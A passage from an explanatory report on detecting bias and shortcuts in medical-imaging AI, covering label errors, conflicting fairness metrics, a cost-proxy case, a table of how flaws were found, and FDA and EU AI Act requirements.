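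Melanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied in 2022 that faults in the data could produce some of these differences. Programs had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and such programs may make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Label errors can therefore make an audit that compares groups less reliable.

*KAISEN* uses the study to justify reporting AUC for every group. AUC alone is not enough to expose under-diagnosis, because it measures only how well a classifier ranks patients. Two groups can have the same AUC even when a single cut-off misses far more sick patients in one of them. The tool therefore also computes several other measures of fairness, and hospitals decide which differences are unacceptable.

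A classifier usually can't satisfy all of these measures. For example, if it detects 80% of disease cases and clears 90% of healthy people in each of two groups, its error rates are equal across the groups. But if 10% of the first group and 30% of the second have the disease, a positive result is correct 47% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second.

Repairing a model can reduce some performance gaps between groups while widening others. AuntMinnieEurope's *Sex disparities in pneumonia AI* reports on a model with an AUC of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. Developers reduced some of the gaps by balancing the training data and penalising the network for encoding sex, but the sensitivity gap grew because sensitivity improved more for men than for women.

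The fault can also lie in what the label measures. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited a widely used American program that selected patients for extra care. It was not a deep network, but any supervised model could have the same problem. The program predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced one measure of the bias by 84%.

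Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) write in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* that most analyses of bias in medical images cover sex, race and sometimes age, and few cover anything else. Automatic searches for subgroups could extend these analyses to other groups. Bissoto and colleagues used subgroups they had discovered in chest X-rays as labels to reduce the biases those subgroups exposed, though only as a proof of concept.

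### What first revealed each flaw

The table counts the cases above, along with the pneumothorax classifier that did worse on patients without a chest drain. It also counts race as a hidden cue, although Gichoya and colleagues did not show that a diagnostic network relied on it.

| First sign of the problem | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or scores compared between groups | Face classifiers, missed diagnoses, medical costs | 3 |
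| A network trained to predict something other than the diagnosis | Hip fractures, photoacoustic machines, race | 3 |
| Worse results on data from elsewhere | Pneumonia, COVID-19 | 2 |
| Heat maps, viewed singly or in groups | Horse tag, aeroplane padding | 2 |
| Counterfactual images | Skin lesions | 1 |
| A radiologist's review of mistakes | Chest drains | 1 |

Explanation methods gave the first sign in three of the 12 cases. They also helped identify the cue in the COVID-19 models after other tests had raised suspicion. In the other cases, the first sign came from the models' outputs or from information that a new network could extract from the images.

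These counts can't be used to calculate detection rates, because nobody knows how many audits failed. Researchers seldom publish audits that found nothing, and flaws that everyone missed go unrecorded. Researchers are also unlikely to report a suspicious heat map that turned out to be harmless, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often false alarms occur. Even a visible flaw can do harm, as in the trial where heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased models.

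The counts also depend on which methods researchers chose to try. Group comparisons are easy to run and need no access to a network's weights, so they may account for many of the successes partly because researchers use them often.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators now ask developers for some of these tests. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test data should represent the patients the device is meant for and be independent of the training data, and developers should monitor devices after release.

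The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is more detailed. It recommends reporting results separately for relevant groups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and examining differences between clinical sites and equipment. Comparing sites or scanners could have exposed the pneumonia and hip-fracture shortcuts. The guidance is not legally binding.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must check their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Their test data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act also requires appropriate protection against adversarial examples. These duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest.

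A developer could report results for every recorded group and still miss an unrecorded shortcut, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray. Products already on sale often lack even these group results. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a review of commercial AI products for radiology, which found that reporting on patnients' demographics and subgroup performance was inadequate for estimating bias.
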